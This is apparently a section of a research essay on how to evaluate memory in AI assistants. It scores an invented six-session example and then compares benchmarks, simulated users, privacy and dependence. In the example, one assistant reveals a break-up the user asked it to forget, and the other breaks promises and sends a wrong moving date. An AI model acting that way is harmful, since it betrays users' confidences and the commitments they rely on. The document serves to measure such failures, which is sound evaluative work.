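### An invented example with six sessions

The following illustration is invented, including all its figures. Ines is moving house and has six sessions with an assistant. The same events happen with assistant A and assistant B:

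| Session | What happens | Entry in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines mentions her break-up with Tom and her salary. She asks to see every email before the assistant sends it, and it agrees. | Standing agreement: show emails first |
| 2 | The assistant promises to raise the deposit when they next discuss the flat in Elm Street. It also agrees to warn her about viewings on Tuesdays, when she works late. | Promise: raise the deposit. Standing agreement: Tuesday warnings |
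| 3 | Ines asks the assistant to forget the break-up and her salary. | Two deletion requests |
| 4 | They discuss Elm Street and write to the agent. The assistant gets her moving date wrong, she corrects it, and the assistant says it will use the right date from now on. | Promise: use the corrected date |
| 5 | Ines's shifts have changed, so she cancels the Tuesday warnings. She needs an email to a van company that gives her moving date. | Release: Tuesday warnings |
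| 6 | Ines arranges a viewing on a Tuesday and wants an email to introduce her to a new flatmate. | None |

Commitments come due on five occasions: the deposit in session 4, the corrected date in session 5, and an email to show her in each of sessions 4, 5 and 6. The Tuesday warnings don't count, because no viewing fell on a Tuesday before she cancelled them.

After the last session, each assistant correctly answers 9 of 10 direct questions about facts that Ines hasn't withdrawn, so they would score the same on a recall benchmark.

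Assistant A keeps all five commitments, but its email to the flatmate mentions the break-up. It also brings up the past in response to 6 of the 20 messages that don't need it, including a warning about the Tuesday shift. Assistant B never uses the withdrawn information and brings up the past in response to only 2 of those 20 messages. It shows Ines all three emails but forgets the deposit. It also gives the van company the old moving date, although it gets the date right when asked directly.

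Both assistants get 8 of 10 dates and 6 of 10 sums right. Ines expects assistant A, which says when it is unsure of a sum, to get 8 dates and 7 sums right. She expects assistant B to get only 5 dates right because of the repeated mistake, but all 10 sums right because of its confident tone.

| Score | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9/10 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Commitments kept (K) | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
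| Misuse of withdrawn information (W) | 1/2 = 50% | 0/2 = 0% |
| Misfire rate (M) | 6/20 = 30% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Trust gap (T) | (0 + 10)/2 = 5 points | (30 + 40)/2 = 35 points |
| Average of K, 100 − W, 100 − M and 100 − T | (100 + 50 + 70 + 95)/4 = 78.75 | (60 + 100 + 90 + 65)/4 = 78.75 |

A and B have the same combined score, but someone who confides in an assistant should prefer B, and someone who needs help with money should prefer A. Different weights would produce a winner without making the choice clearer. A leads 83 to 75 if K counts double, and B leads 83 to 73 if W counts double.

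Average trust would hide the difference too, because Ines expects 75% of the answers to be right with either assistant.

The controls show whether memory helps B keep its commitments, which none of these figures measure. Suppose that B's model, with its memory off, still shows Ines every draft by default, and so keeps three of the five commitments without remembering any of them. If it also keeps three with its own memory on, and all five when given the ledger, its normalized score for commitments is (60 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0. B's memory would then have scored 90% for recall without helping it keep any more commitments.

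Six sessions with one user are far too few for a reliable comparison. If the occasions were independent, keeping five commitments out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100%, and keeping three out of five would give 15% to 95%. A usable test would need many users and an error margin that accounts for the number of both users and occasions.

### How close existing tests come

MemReal-Bench covers more of this than most tests. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced a month of conversations between real users and fictional characters to personas and patterns of behaviour, from which a model wrote new conversations. The benchmark has 511 direct questions about facts and 310 situations in which something from the past should affect the reply. For example, if the user has asked a character to keep a certain distance, the character can pass by keeping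 it, without mentioning the request.

Of the 310 situations, 47 concern the relationship, which covers familiarity, distance and commitments:

| Memory | Direct questions | All situations | Relationship situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 25.5% |
| A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% | 27.7% |
| MindMem | 82.6% | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| The correct memories, supplied by the researchers | 96.7% | 50.7% | 42.6% |

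A model given the correct memories could answer almost any question about them but used them properly in only about half the situations. MindMem, the researchers' own system, did better because it also gave the model an interpretation of what the user might need. On the normalized scale, where the "none" condition is 0 and the correct memories are 1, MindMem scores (59.03 − 8.71) / (50.65 − 8.71) = 1.20, so perfect memory isn't an upper limit on good conduct. The lower limit is also debatable, because the "none" condition removed the ten most recent turns of the current conversation as well as the memories.

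Jia and colleagues examined 100 of MindMem's failures and found that in 64 of them, the prompt already contained the necessary memory. They also report factual recall and use in context separately, which avoids the problem with the combined score for Ines's assistants.

Every situation in MemReal-Bench requires a memory, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system uses one when it shouldn't. The tested system took no part in the earlier sessions, and no user relies on its answers. The relationship score also doesn't separate broken commitments from misplaced familiarity.

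Other tests cover different parts of the design:

| Test | System takes part in earlier sessions | What it tracks over time | Chance to repair | Measure of users' trust | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemReal-Bench | No | Facts, preferences and the relationship | No | None | No memory and correct memories |
| DyadMem | No | Facts about the user and how to work with them | No | None | Correct memories |
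| AMemGym | Yes | The user's changing circumstances | No | None | Random answers and correct information |
| MemPABench | In 94 of 99 sessions | How the user wants the assistant to behave | Yes, after users' corrections | None, but simulated users rate its behaviour | No memory and correct preferences |
| MemUse | Yes, in the original study | Users' references to the past | Not by design | None, but real users rate their satisfaction | A summary of past sessions |

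Only MemUse has ratings from real users over several months. Across its seven memory settings, accuracy on existing recall benchmarks ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, while average satisfaction hardly changed. In the 48 sessions where users referred to the past and gave usable ratings, they were more satisfied when the reply showed memory of the subject. The association was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

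Sumida and colleagues randomly assigned a memory setting to each session. This makes the settings easier to compare, but no participant built a history with a single version of the companion. Every version also received at least a summary of earlier conversations. The study therefore can't show how a relationship would develop with an assistant that reliably remembered or reliably forgot.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

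Most of these tests depend on simulated users, who may not behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with them. A simulated Ines might forgive the wrong moving date more easily than a real person would.

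*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The choice of user model made little difference in AMemGym, which fixes the user's opening lines and asks multiple-choice questions. This design probably leaves the simulator less room to affect the score.

Simulated users seem least suitable for measuring trust. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to try to reproduce the Rel-A.I. experiment, in which 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on 83% to 90% of confidently worded answers, depending on the topic, and on 6% to 15% of hesitant ones. The most accurate simulation was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.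 Its estimates of how reliance varied by topic were less accurate than assuming that topic made no difference.

The models were fairly old and small, so newer ones may do better. For now, simulated users can create many occasions for an assistant to keep a promise, misuse a withdrawn fact or misfire, but the trust gap should be measured with real people.

### Privacy, tact and dependence

Studies with people create a privacy problem, and the ledger makes it worse because testers have to record exactly what the user asked the assistant to forget in order to detect its misuse. RealCompanion's ten users agreed to public release, but that would be a lot to ask of people whose records included such requests. MemReal-Bench protects its source users by publishing only synthetic conversations, but this also removes the real reactions that a relationship test needs. A compromise would be to plant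 invented secrets in otherwise real conversations and publish only the scores.

People also disagree about tact. In MemReal-Bench, agreement between human judges (kappa) was 0.85 on direct questions but only 0.61 on whether a reply made proper use of the past. In MemUse, agreement on a similar judgement was 0.57, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.78. Disagreement is less of a problem for commitments and withdrawn information, where the ledger records what the assistant should have done. For misfires, judges can decide whether a reply mentioned the past, but only the user can say whether the mention was unwelcome.

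What counts as good conduct also depends on the role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes a lonely and depressed user whose chatbot changes the subject and recommends seeking help elsewhere. This might be reasonable from a maths tutor but would look like a serious fault in a mental health app. What counts as good conduct can also vary for the same person. In MemPABench, it differed between work and personal life for 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference.

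The ledger can record each user's stated wishes, so testers don't have to impose one standard on everyone. It can't capture unstated expectations, which may vary between cultures. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones here as well. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulations represented speakers of African American English and Indian English worst. Testers who recruit real participants should publish results for different groups and check whether the assistant serves them equally well.

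The most serious objection is that developers who optimize for trust may make users dependent. Trust beyond what the assistant deserves at least does not improve the trust gap. If assistant A sounded more confident about its sums and Ines expected 9 correct answers out of 10 instead of 7, the gap for sums would widen from 10 points to 30.

A user can know exactly how reliable an assistant is and still depend on it too much. For example, she might correctly expect good advice about a quarrel with her sister, but gradually stop talking to her sister. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) argues that chatbots for emotional support should also preserve people's ability to cope on their own and their connections with other people. Scores for individual replies don't measure either of these. Testers would have to follow real users for months, ask whom else they turn to for help, and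 preferably compare them with similar people who don't use the assistant. Earp and colleagues point out that the company behind an assistant also shapes the relationship. If the company earns more when people depend on its product, someone else should run the part of the evaluation that measures dependence.
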